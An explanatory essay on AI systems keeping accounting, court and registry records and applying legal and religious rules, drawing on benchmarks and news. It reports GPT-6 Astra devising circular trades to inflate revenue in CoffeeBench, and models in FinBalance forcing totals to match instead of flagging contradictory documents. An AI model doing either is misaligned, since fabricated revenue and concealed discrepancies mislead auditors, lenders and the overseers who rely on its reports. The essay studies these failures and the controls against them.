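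The month-end tasks are also easier than a real close in that a bad accrual in one task could not affect another. *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* (Chun, 2026) reports that models carried nothing over from one task to the next.

Chun concludes that AI needs validation rules and formal controls around it, which is roughly what DualEntry sells. *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, from Digits, another seller of accounting software, has a title more favourable to AI. It compares AI models with outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The test covers only the classification of transactions, and Digits says its own product has led all its benchmarks. An earlier Digits test found that no general-purpose model scored above 70 per cent on nearly 18,000 transactions, so models may well have improved, though the samples differ.

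### Tests with a company's files

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to a real month-end close. The AI company Mercor built the test with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent, so this test isn't fully independent either. It contains ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end, with an accounting system, spreadsheets, PDFs and deliberate contradictions between files. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped create the test and its 160 tasks.

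A typical task requires the model to find and read seven or eight files. The experts broke a good answer into about 14 facts or judgements, and the main score is the share of these that a model gets right. Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5. Schedules and accruals were the hardest category for nearly every model, and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0 per cent on them.

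Each model tried every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 produced at least one fully correct answer on 21.5 per cent of tasks, more than any other model. But the most reliable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was fully correct all eight times on only 2.6 per cent of tasks, or about four of the 160.

Partial scores make models look closer to usable than they are, because closing the books requires nearly every figure to be right. If a task has 14 parts and mistakes are independent, a model must get 99.6 per cent of the parts right to complete 95 per cent of tasks without an error.

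A language model graded the answers by deciding whether an answer met one specific criterion at a time. It matched the majority view of three experts on 97 per cent of 1,687 criteria. This task is easier than rating whole documents, which AI judges did badly in the DELEGATE-52 study.

Benchek and colleagues also examined low-scoring runs from the three best models to find out why models fail. Reasoning errors accounted for between 59 and 79 per cent of the failures, and only about a quarter came from missing information or not following instructions. Replacing the simple software around the model with a more elaborate version, designed to resemble Ramp's, raised scores by 1.2 points on average. This is some evidence that better surrounding software will not soon make up for the models' weaknesses, although neither version checked the finished answer against an outside source.

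In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) show that one kind of software helps a lot. They gave six models bundles of documents such as invoices, contracts and bank statements, and asked for journal entries, the documents supporting each entry, and a final balance sheet (a statement of what a business owns and owes). The best model's balance sheets were exactly right in 46 per cent of cases. The six included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash but none of this year's strongest models.

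The entries were often right even when the sums were wrong. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were right 6.7 per cent of the time, but when an ordinary program calculated them from the same entries, 47.3 per cent were right. An institution that uses a model to make entries should therefore let its accounting software calculate the balances.

Software couldn't fix the references to documents so easily. In a smaller set of records that Tumpati and colleagues examined more closely, 52 per cent of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Firmer instructions to cite carefully barely changed this. An auditor who followed such a reference would find an invoice for something else and would have to treat the correct entry as unsupported.

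Nearly a third of the records contained a deliberate contradiction, such as two documents with different closing balances. The correct response was to report the conflict and produce no balance sheet. Tumpati and colleagues then let models revise their work once, after a program showed them where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. In three families of models, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the smaller models became worse at identifying contradictions, by 13 to 52 points.

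A likely reason is that the system treats a message about mismatched totals as an instruction to make them match. The models in AccountingBench faced similar pressure when they had to close the books for one period after another. An institution can reduce this pressure by letting the system finish a task with an unexplained difference on record, and by not counting that as a failure.

### Why accountants do better with AI than AI does alone

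Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT found much more positive results when they studied accountants who use AI as an assistant. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed data from 79 small and mid-sized firms whose accounting software includes AI. The company that sells this software was their research partner. According to *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025), accountants who used AI supported more clients and completed monthly statements 7.5 days sooner. They also spent less time on routine processing, by about 8.5 per cent of working time, or roughly three and a half hours a week.

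Accountants normally took about 21.6 days to close a month's books, so closing them 7.5 days faster takes around 14 days. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports this as a 35 per cent reduction.

These are comparisons between accountants who use AI and those who don't, and well-run firms may be quicker both to adopt new software and to close their books. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the registration of a planned experiment, Choi and Xie acknowledge that the firms chose to use AI. They designed the experiment to avoid this problem by assigning AI at random. In an early pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

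Ledgers also became 12 per cent more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts in use. For example, a firm might divide payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. More detail is useful if the entries are right, but the number of accounts would be the same if the firm recorded some bonuses under meals by mistake.

Allowing for these doubts, the study is consistent with the failures of models working alone, because the accountants used AI for a different job. Experienced accountants used it more to categorise transactions and less for accruals, so they kept for themselves the work that models do worst.

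Suppose that software suggests categories for 1,000 payments a month and gets 92 per cent right, leaving 80 wrong. It marks 150 suggestions as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. If an accountant investigates only those 150 payments instead of all 1,000 and corrects the 60 errors, 20 mistakes remain in the ledger. If she accepts every suggestion, all 80 remain.

Choi and Xie found signs of both habits. Experienced accountants intervened more when the software's confidence was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept its suggestions even then. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports the researchers' concern that accountants in general still tended to follow the software on uncertain transactions. The benefit of the software therefore depends partly on the accountant's experience, and a firm that replaces its senior accountants with cheaper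 juniors because it has AI could lose much of that benefit.

A person can also get information that isn't in the files. If the £600 payment has no invoice, the bakery's accountant can phone the oven company. She resolves differences before she locks the month, so the next month starts from sound balances. The models in AccountingBench had to build on the balances they had left from earlier months, including any errors.

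### AI as auditor

An auditor examines finished accounts to judge whether outsiders can rely on them. Checking an entry is often easier than making one, so a model that can't keep the books might still help audit them.

*AuditBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real financial tables combined with artificial transactions and planted errors. The models could identify errors when they had the transaction history, but they had trouble explaining the errors, citing the relevant accounting standards, correcting the statements and carrying out a complete audit. Explanations matter because a company can dispute an auditor's objection, and an auditor who can't give a reason will have difficulty defending it.

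*AuditBench* didn't systematically vary the size of the errors, as *FinVerBench* (2026) points out, so it can't show how small an error a model would notice. A £60,000 error is much easier to spot in a bakery's accounts than in a supermarket chain's.

Fraud is harder to find than error because someone has tried to make the accounts look right. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses company filings from American enforcement cases to test whether models can identify misleading explanations and the type of misconduct. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning weren't consistently better than other models. The study covered open models of up to 32 billion parameters and only a few larger commercial ones, so the strongest current models might do better.

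AI systems may also commit fraud themselves. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), from the AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, six AI agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. When the agents were under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or profit. Whether the trades went ahead depended on the other agent involved, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them.

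In a simple circular trade, one company sells coffee to another for £10,000 and buys it back for the same price. Both can report £10,000 of extra revenue, though neither has earned anything. Each sale has an invoice and a real payment, so the ledger balances and the bank reconciliation succeeds. To find the problem, an auditor has to ask what business reason the companies had for the trade.

None of these tests had a model audit books it kept itself, but it would probably do badly, because a model that misreads a type of invoice when entering it will probably misread it again when checking. Suppose a ledger of 10,000 entries contains 200 errors, and a reviewer with independent judgement catches 80 per cent of them, leaving 40. If the reviewer is instead the same model and repeats its misreading in 120 of the 200 cases, it can catch only the other 80 errors. At the same 80 per cent rate, it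 catches 64 of those and leaves 136 errors in the ledger, more than three times as many.

A model that checks its own ledger entry in a new session won't remember making the entry, but it still tends to misread the invoice. A model from another company helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, which the office can measure by running both models on the same test cases and counting the errors they share. Outside evidence, such as a balance the auditor gets directly from the bank, helps whichever model does the checking.

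In *FinBalance*, the models that received feedback on their totals had to repair their own work, and some became worse at noticing that the documents themselves were inconsistent. An auditing model that can also edit the ledger would be in much the same position, since it could make the books agree instead of reporting the error. An audit only requires reading the ledger and listing problems, so the model doesn't need permission to change anything.

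### How financial firms use agents

Large financial firms already use many agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20,000 employees of the American bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written software changes each week after human review. The DBS and Stripe agents prepare work for people, and none of these examples involves an agent closing a company's books alone.

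Software companies offer agents for some of the work of closing the books. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system with separate agents for accruals, for depreciation (spreading an asset's cost over its useful life), and for matching invoices between companies in the same group. Separating the tasks lets a company test and restrict each agent on its own, but someone still has to check that their results are consistent.

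Hsu, a former head of the agency that supervises America's national banks, and his colleagues argue that firms have no common way to describe what an AI agent may do. In April 2026 American bank regulators left generative AI and agents out of their guidance on managing model risk, which widened the gap. Their working draft from September proposes a *reliability profile* for each agent in use, stating how independently and in what setting it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it.

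The draft defines five levels of independence. The examples in the last column apply them to a ledger.

| Level | What the agent does | Example for a ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Reads and suggests | Lists payments that have no matching invoice |
| T1 | Carries out single actions on request | Posts one invoice when the bookkeeper asks |
| T2 | Works through several steps, with a person approving every important action | Prepares the bank reconciliation and waits for approval before posting corrections |
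| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help if uncertain | Closes the month and refers unexplained differences to an accountant |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | Posts bank fees below £50 |

T4 can be safer than T3. An agent that can post only small bank fees can do little damage, but one that closes the monthly books is safe only if it identifies uncertain cases and an accountant responds to them properly.

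Hsu and colleagues classify agents by what happens in practice. If the approval log shows that an accountant accepts everything within seconds, an agent that the firm describes as T2 counts as T3. To test whether reviewers check what they approve, Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally showing them wrong entries, with software ready to block those entries, and recording how many the reviewers catch.

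Replacing the language model, adding a tool or removing a control can also invalidate a profile until the firm repeats the relevant tests. Retesting could be a considerable burden if the supplier updates its model every few months.

A firm can write the most basic profile from its own documents without running the agent. Higher levels require tests in the firm's own environment, first by the firm and then by an independent assessor. A lender or auditor who sees a profile should therefore check its level first. The proposal is untested, and its first planned step is to see whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words.

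The draft also ranks actions by how hard they are to undo. In its example, an agent that handles problem payments may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but may not move money. By that ranking, posting to a ledger seems fairly safe at first, since an accountant can reverse a wrong entry with a new one. But once the bakery has locked its March accounts and a bank has lent money based on them, reversing the entry corrects the ledger but doesn't undo the loan.

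## Keeping legal records and applying legal rules

Many legal records can't be checked against an outside source, the way an accountant checks a ledger against a bank statement, because the record itself creates the right or duty. A debtor has to pay because a judge ordered it, and a buyer owns a house because the registry entered her name. Courts and registries keep court files, maintain public registers, and apply rules to cases, and an AI system can do a different kind of damage in each of these jobs.

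### What gives a legal record its force

Suppose a builder sues a customer for £9,000 and wins. The court's file contains the claim, the defence, a transcript of the hearing and the judge's order. The clerk who keeps the file certifies that a copy matches the order but doesn't decide what the order says, and the bailiff who collects the debt relies on the copy being accurate. If an AI system doing the clerk's job corrects what looks like a slip in the sum, it damages the record even if the correction is sensible, because the decision to change the sum belongs to the judge.

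Statute gives public registers their legal force, and some have much more than others. The state guarantees entries in the land register of England and Wales and pays compensation for mistakes. Britain's company register is weaker because, although a certificate of incorporation is conclusive evidence that a company was properly registered, the state doesn't compensate a supplier who trusted a false list of directors. A birth certificate is evidence of a birth, but a court can reject it if better evidence turns up.

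When a builder and his customer take a dispute to court, the judge's decision binds them because the law gives the judge that power. Other people accept the decision partly because the judge gives reasons that a higher court can examine. If the customer thinks the judge misread the contract, she can appeal and point to the paragraph with the mistake. This safeguard fails if the stated reasons rest on sources that don't exist, or if they aren't the reasons the decision was actually based on.

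### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers in countries such as the United States and Britain support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. Each citation follows a fixed pattern of names, volume, page, court and year, which a language model can easily fill in for a case that never happened. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor.

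We can't tell from the database how often filings contain such errors, because false citations that nobody checks never enter it. Courts have also become more alert, so part of the growth probably reflects better detection.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by LawDistrict, which sells legal forms, of 3,609 errors. Citations to non-existent cases made up 53 per cent, misdescribed real cases 26 per cent, and false quotations 20 per cent. A program that looked up every citation and searched for every quotation could flag up to 73 per cent of the known errors with little effort. Somebody has to read the cases to find the rest. These errors are probably undercounted, because an invented case is much easier to expose than a slanted summary of a real one.

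People without a lawyer accounted for 60 per cent of the American cases, but specialist tools also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering. The researchers tested products from 2024, so current ones may do better.

Most false quotations and citations in AI-assisted legal filings are easy to find by checking the sources. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana sanctioned a lawyer after finding seven false or misrepresented quotations in a motion. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk had already caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reviewing it. In New York,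 a lawyer told the court that she had manually compared citations with legal databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes the magistrate as calling this obviously untrue, because looking up any of the fabricated cases would have immediately revealed the fabrication.

Penalties vary a lot. The Louisiana lawyer paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course, and the New York lawyer paid $2,500. In another case Charlotin lists, Alabama's Supreme Court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200 and referred the lawyer to the state bar. Many people without lawyers received only a warning.

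### When a court adopts the mistake

A false citation in a brief is one side's error. It becomes part of the court's record if the judge repeats it, and this can happen easily in the United States, where trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Payne v. State*, a murder case in Georgia, it went as follows:

1. A prosecutor used AI software to write a brief opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence. It cited cases that don't exist and others that don't support the point.
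2. She then drafted most of the trial court's order refusing the new trial, again with false citations.
3. The judge issued the order in September 2025.
4. Payne appealed, and the prosecutor's brief to the Georgia Supreme Court misused more cases.
5. In March 2026, after both sides had finished their arguments, the chief justice asked the prosecutor about the citations.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026) quotes the prosecutor's reply that she did not believe the state had supplied the citations. The court listed nine false or misused citations, and she later found twelve more in her trial court filings. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.’s Office, Over “Vehement” Dissent* (2026), the court temporarily barred her from practising before it, cancelled the trial court's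 order and sent the case back. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* adds that neither side's lawyers may draft the new order. Payne, who was not at fault for the citations, had to wait longer for a decision on her appeal.

In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports that a law clerk in his office had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the draft went out without the usual review.

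*"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) describes how a federal judge replaced an order after the state's lawyers asked about it. The original disappeared from the public docket, and the replacement carried the original's date even though the court filed it three days later. A trustworthy record keeps a mistaken entry visible beside its correction, but in this case the state's lawyers had to file their own copy of the original and ask the court to put it back.

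The replacement still cited a 1974 decision that doesn't exist. A local newspaper reported this within days, but the judge later incorporated the replacement into a longer-lasting injunction. According to the opinion as quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan blog post, the federal court of appeals discovered the false citation at a hearing more than a year after the newspaper did.

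*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the appeals court cancelled the injunction on 22 October 2026 and gave the case to another judge. Judge Wingate had called the errors clerical. The appeals court objected that he had cut the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them, according to passages reproduced in The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). It also thought he had misread the law, so the AI errors were only part of the reason for removing him from the case.

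A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it relied on non-existent authorities. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an Oklahoma judge who admitted that ChatGPT had supplied two invented cases for one of his orders.

### How a false citation can spread

A lawyer can expose an invented case in a brief by looking it up, but the error is harder to find once a court has relied on the case. Suppose a judge rules that tenants may withhold rent for a broken lift, and cites an invented decision as authority. The ruling is real, so a lawyer who cites it the next year can find it in any database and confirm that the judge held this. To discover the problem, she would have to check the ruling's own sources, which lawyers in a hurry rarely do. If a second judge follows the first, later lawyers will have two genuine rulings to cite.

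The harm from a mistaken ruling depends partly on the court's rank. American trial rulings don't bind other judges, but a published appeal decision usually binds the courts below. Appeals also correct some mistakes, as in Georgia and Mississippi, but many losing parties never appeal, often because they can't afford to.

Cancelling a ruling doesn't delete its text, and even orders that punish lawyers for citing invented cases often list those cases. *Handling Hallucinations* is mainly about how legal databases, which have to deal with these records, show authorities that never existed. An AI research tool that searches these databases could retrieve a cancelled ruling and present its false citation as genuine. A court can reduce this risk by marking the citation as invented wherever it appears, as well as marking the ruling as cancelled.

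### What registries have handed to AI systems

Registries have been more cautious in using AI than some lawyers. HM Land Registry's AI tools mostly search guidance and extract data from old records, while rule-based software makes the automated changes to the register. Denmark's Business Authority, which keeps the country's company register, has used machine-learning models to pick out suspicious filings for staff to investigate. Such models influence which entries a person looks at, though they don't make any entries themselves.

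Published error rates for these uses are scarce, and registries more often report the time they save. A single accuracy figure would also be easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 new companies are fraudulent, and a model flags 5,000 companies, including 800 of the fraudulent ones. It has classified 95.6 per cent of companies correctly, but a model that flagged nothing would be right 99 per cent of the time and catch no fraud. The registry needs to know that 200 fraudulent companies got through and that staff had to examine 4,200 honest ones. It can estimate the number of frauds missed only by investigating a random sample of the companies that the model did not flag.

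A registry that uses an AI system to copy data from scanned deeds should publish the system's error rates for each type of field, since a missing mortgage does far more harm than a misspelt street name.

### Language models and judges on the same case

Applying a legal rule requires making a decision, not just faithfully recording someone else's. Researchers have compared how judges and language models make such decisions. The best-known comparison began with an experiment on judges alone. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied from judge to judge whether an earlier decision supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic in legally irrelevant ways.

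The earlier decision had no detectable effect on the judges' rulings, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendants' characteristics. Judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendants' characteristics. When 91 students from elite law schools decided the same case, the precedent strongly affected their decisions and sympathy didn't, according to *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

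In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its results with those of 31 judges. Like the students, the model followed precedent and disregarded sympathy. The researchers tried to make it more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or by telling it outright to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the researchers lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

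In a later experiment, judges and AI models had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident case. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports Posner's account of the experiment in an April 2026 lecture. The judges reached inconsistent results and made some mistakes of fact and law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Any departure from the law counted as an error, but some legal tests deliberately leave room for discretion, so some of the judges' errors may have been legitimate choices.

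### Is consistency a merit?

Many people would want a judge to ignore whether a defendant is likeable, because two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get the same result. A defendant also can't appeal against a dislike that the judge never mentioned, as they could against the judge's reading of a precedent.

Posner and Saran argue, in a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They also argue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like students and professionals judge better than students.

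That argument assumes that where judges differ from students, the judges are better. But experience might also make people more confident in following their sympathies. And the experiment didn't really test the ability that Posner and Saran value. Departing from a rule because it would ruin an innocent person is different from upholding fewer convictions when defendants are likeable. GPT-4o could be bad at the first and still be right not to do the second.

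The evidence about judges is also less settled than the comparison suggests. With 31 judges, only about 15 saw each defendant, so the true effect of sympathy could be much smaller than 45 points. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, ran the original car accident experiment with 61 federal judges and found no evidence that sympathy affected them and, at best, weak evidence that the law did. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, found no effect of precedent among 299 judges in seven countries. The judges' loose attachment to precedent in these experiments is therefore better established than their response to sympathy.

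In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) came closer to testing how decision-makers weigh rules against fairness. They compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons made little difference. Unlike Posner and Saran, Katz and Zamir found that mentioning sympathy or asking for a prediction made the models somewhat less rigid, though the models were still far more rigid than people.

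Rewording a benefits office's instructions from "apply the rules" to "reach a fair result" could therefore change the outcome of thousands of borderline claims.

The choice of model can matter as much. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a Vanderbilt Law School paper by researchers with ties to a vendor, reports 158,388 answers from five models on whether to break a contract when an alternative had become more profitable. Suppose a seller has promised a machine for £10,000, and another buyer offers £15,000. If the first buyer would have to pay £12,000 elsewhere, the seller can break the contract, pay £2,000 in compensation and still be £3,000 better off. When the prompt didn't give the model a lawyer's role, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent of the time. The task was to give advice, so the models might differ less as judges. But even if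 each model is consistent, an institution that changed supplier would still get a different policy.

### Newer tests of legal judgment

The models in most of these experiments are more than a year old. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests newer ones for two opposite faults: applying a rule too rigidly and using discretion without a legal basis. The table shows the share of answers that came closest to the reference judgment and to each fault.

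| Model | Reference judgment | Too rigid | No legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with legal search | 80.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The weaker models were more often lawless than rigid, so formalism isn't a fixed trait of language models. A tool for searching legal sources almost eliminated Qwen's ungrounded answers but made it slightly more rigid. That trade-off is good for routine claims but questionable for hard cases. The margins of error are wide, between 5 and 9 percentage points either way for the reference judgment, and the scores depend on how the benchmark defines the right balance.

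Tests that use people as the standard have a similar difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. If three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years for one crime, the average is 5, and the judges' sentences differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A model that answers 6 differs by only one year. This is good evidence that the model avoids extreme sentences, which matters to a defendant who would otherwise have received nine years. But the judge who gave two years may have noticed something important that the others missed.

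Some legal tests depend on what ordinary people think. For example, courts often have to decide whether somebody behaved reasonably. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) found that 26 models' answers to 25 such questions generally tracked people's answers.

Models do less well on questions that divide judges. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) took its questions from real cases that split the court and called each model 10,000 times. GPT-4o picked the actual winner 54 per cent of the time, though even a good model would probably score only a little above half on such close cases. More worryingly, GPT-4o gave the same answer as Claude 3.5 79 per cent of the time. A court that used a second model to check the first would often get the same answer, whether or not it was right.

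### Whether the reasons are real

A ruling needs sound reasoning as well as a correct result, because judges review the reasons on appeal. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but under 40 per cent for legal reasoning. One examiner said of a model's draft judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". An AI grader's marks also differed substantially from the examiners', so the chamber couldn't have relied on it to find the bad drafts.

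Better models will write better reasons, but Posner points out in his lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The war crimes experiment suggests the same of judges, who wrote about precedent after apparently responding to the defendant. Lawyers can deal with this in a judge by studying her record over many years, asking her to withdraw from a case, and persuading her colleagues on appeal. An institution can test a model in a way it can't test a judge, by rerunning a case with one fact changed, such as the builder's surname, to see whether the result changes. This would make hidden influences easier to find in a model than in a judge, if someone outside the institution has the access to run such tests.

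AI may first be allowed to decide disputes in private arbitration, because an arbitrator's power comes largely from the parties' agreement. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided from documents, with a human arbitrator who reviews and signs the award. A builder and a customer who both choose it for a small claim accept its faults in return for a cheaper decision. Criminal defendants have not agreed to this, and the law in many countries restricts decisions made by software alone.

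### Albania's minister and the Emirates' law-drafting office

Two governments have announced plans to give AI systems much larger roles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain documents.

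The legal transfer of power was much smaller than the title of minister suggests. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he remained answerable for what it did. The usage figures the government gave at the time counted documents issued through the portal, so they provide no evidence about tenders. To judge the claim about corruption, one would need to know how many tenders Diella evaluated, whether more companies bid, how prices compared with official estimates, and how often appeals overturned its choices.

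An AI system that nobody can bribe can still award a rigged contract. If an official writes an ambulance tender with a requirement that only one company's vehicle meets, a system that scores the bids correctly will choose that company. In December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender rigging. The allegations, which were unproven and concerned people rather than the software, still show why it matters who controls such a system and who writes the tenders it receives.

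In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to link legislation to court rulings and data on public services, and to suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. It also announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The emirate of Abu Dhabi separately plans to automate all its government processes by 2027.

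An AI system that suggests amendments or advises a cabinet doesn't gain the power to make law, which stays with the country's rulers. But ministers who receive a hundred finished drafts may change few of them, in which case most of the laws' content would come from the system. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast of speed. Quality needs other measures, such as how many amendments the government has to correct within a year and how often courts find that new provisions contradict older ones. Speed can also make errors harder to correct. If a drafting system misreads one definition and repeats the error in thirty laws before the first dispute reaches a court, people will already have signed contracts and paid fines under all thirty.

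## Religious codes and who may interpret them

A court's ruling takes effect because the state will enforce it. Most religious bodies can't force people to comply, although some states enforce parts of religious law, as in Israel, where rabbinical courts decide Jewish divorces. Elsewhere, a religious ruling on marriage, food or prayer works only as long as believers accept it. Believers have accepted some religious codes for more than a thousand years.

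Religious communities use methods that serve the same purposes as in any trusted record, such as making entries hard to alter and open to challenge. The community agrees on a text and sets rules for copying it. A Jewish scribe writing a Torah scroll must copy from an existing text, not from memory, and a single missing letter makes the scroll unfit for synagogue readings until a scribe corrects it. Scholars record who passed a teaching to whom, and ordination shows believers who may interpret the text. Registers list marriages, ordinations and the foods that a certifying body has approved.

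### The chain of narrators behind a hadith

A *hadith* is a report of something the prophet Muhammad said, did or silently approved. It consists of the content and the *isnad*, the chain of people who passed it on until somebody wrote it down (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, *IslamicMMLU*, 2026). Scholars grade each report as authentic, good, weak or fabricated.

The collection that al-Bukhari compiled in the ninth century opens with a report that deeds depend on intentions. Its chain has six links:

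1. Umar, later the second caliph, heard it from Muhammad.
2. Alqama ibn Waqqas heard it from Umar.
3. Muhammad ibn Ibrahim heard it from Alqama.
4. Yahya ibn Sa'id heard it from Muhammad ibn Ibrahim.
5. Sufyan ibn Uyayna heard it from Yahya.
6. Al-Humaydi heard it from Sufyan and told al-Bukhari.

To grade the report, a scholar asks whether each pair of narrators could have met, and whether each narrator was honest and had a good memory. Biographical dictionaries of narrators help answer these questions. The scholar also compares the report with versions that came through other people.

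Many people heard the report from Yahya, but the accepted chains all run through the same four people up to him. That comparison therefore can't reveal a mistake that Alqama made, however many later versions agree. Scholars accept the report because they consider all four reliable.

### The file behind a Catholic annulment

The Catholic Church doesn't recognise civil divorce as ending a valid marriage, but a church court can find that a marriage was never valid, for instance because one spouse had secretly ruled out having children. Suppose Maria asks for such a finding. Her file will contain her petition, statements from both spouses and their witnesses, and the arguments of the *defender of the bond*, an official who must argue that the marriage is valid. The court's records are void unless a notary signs them.

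Normally three judges decide, and they may annul the marriage only if the evidence makes them morally certain that it was invalid. Maria, her husband or the defender can appeal. Once the judgment takes effect, the Church notes it in its marriage and baptism registers. If Maria wants to marry again in another country, the priest there will ask for a recent baptism certificate and see the note without reading the file.

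Any qualified scholar can dispute a hadith's authenticity grade, but only judges appointed by the Catholic Church can annul a marriage under canon law. A professor of canon law without that appointment could not annul it, even if they knew the file better than the judges did.

### Harari's argument

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI will take over anything made of words. The transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) gives his reasoning:

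1. If thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people.
2. If laws and religions consist of words, AI will therefore take them over too.
3. Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and people have authority in it only because they learn those words.
4. No human can read and remember every Jewish book, but AI easily can.

Harari then asked what happens to a religion of the book when the greatest expert on the book is AI. The Christian Post's headline, *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026), omits the "if" from the second step. But Harari raised the possibility that spirituality is more than words, and said that people's place in the future depends on how much they value feelings and wisdom that words can't express.

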